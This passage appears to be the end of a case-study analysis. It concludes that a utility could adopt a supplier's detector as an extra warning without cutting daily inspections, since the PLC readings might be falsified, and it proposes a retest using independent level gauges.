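Buying the detector and switching to weekly visits would make the average delay longer than it is today, even if nobody falsified the readings. Buying it and keeping the daily visits would shorten the delay, whether or not anyone falsified the readings. The utility could therefore approve the detector as an extra warning but not as a reason to cut inspections. If the supplier wants to try again, the utility can install level gauges on separate connections and ask for a new test with false PLC readings.
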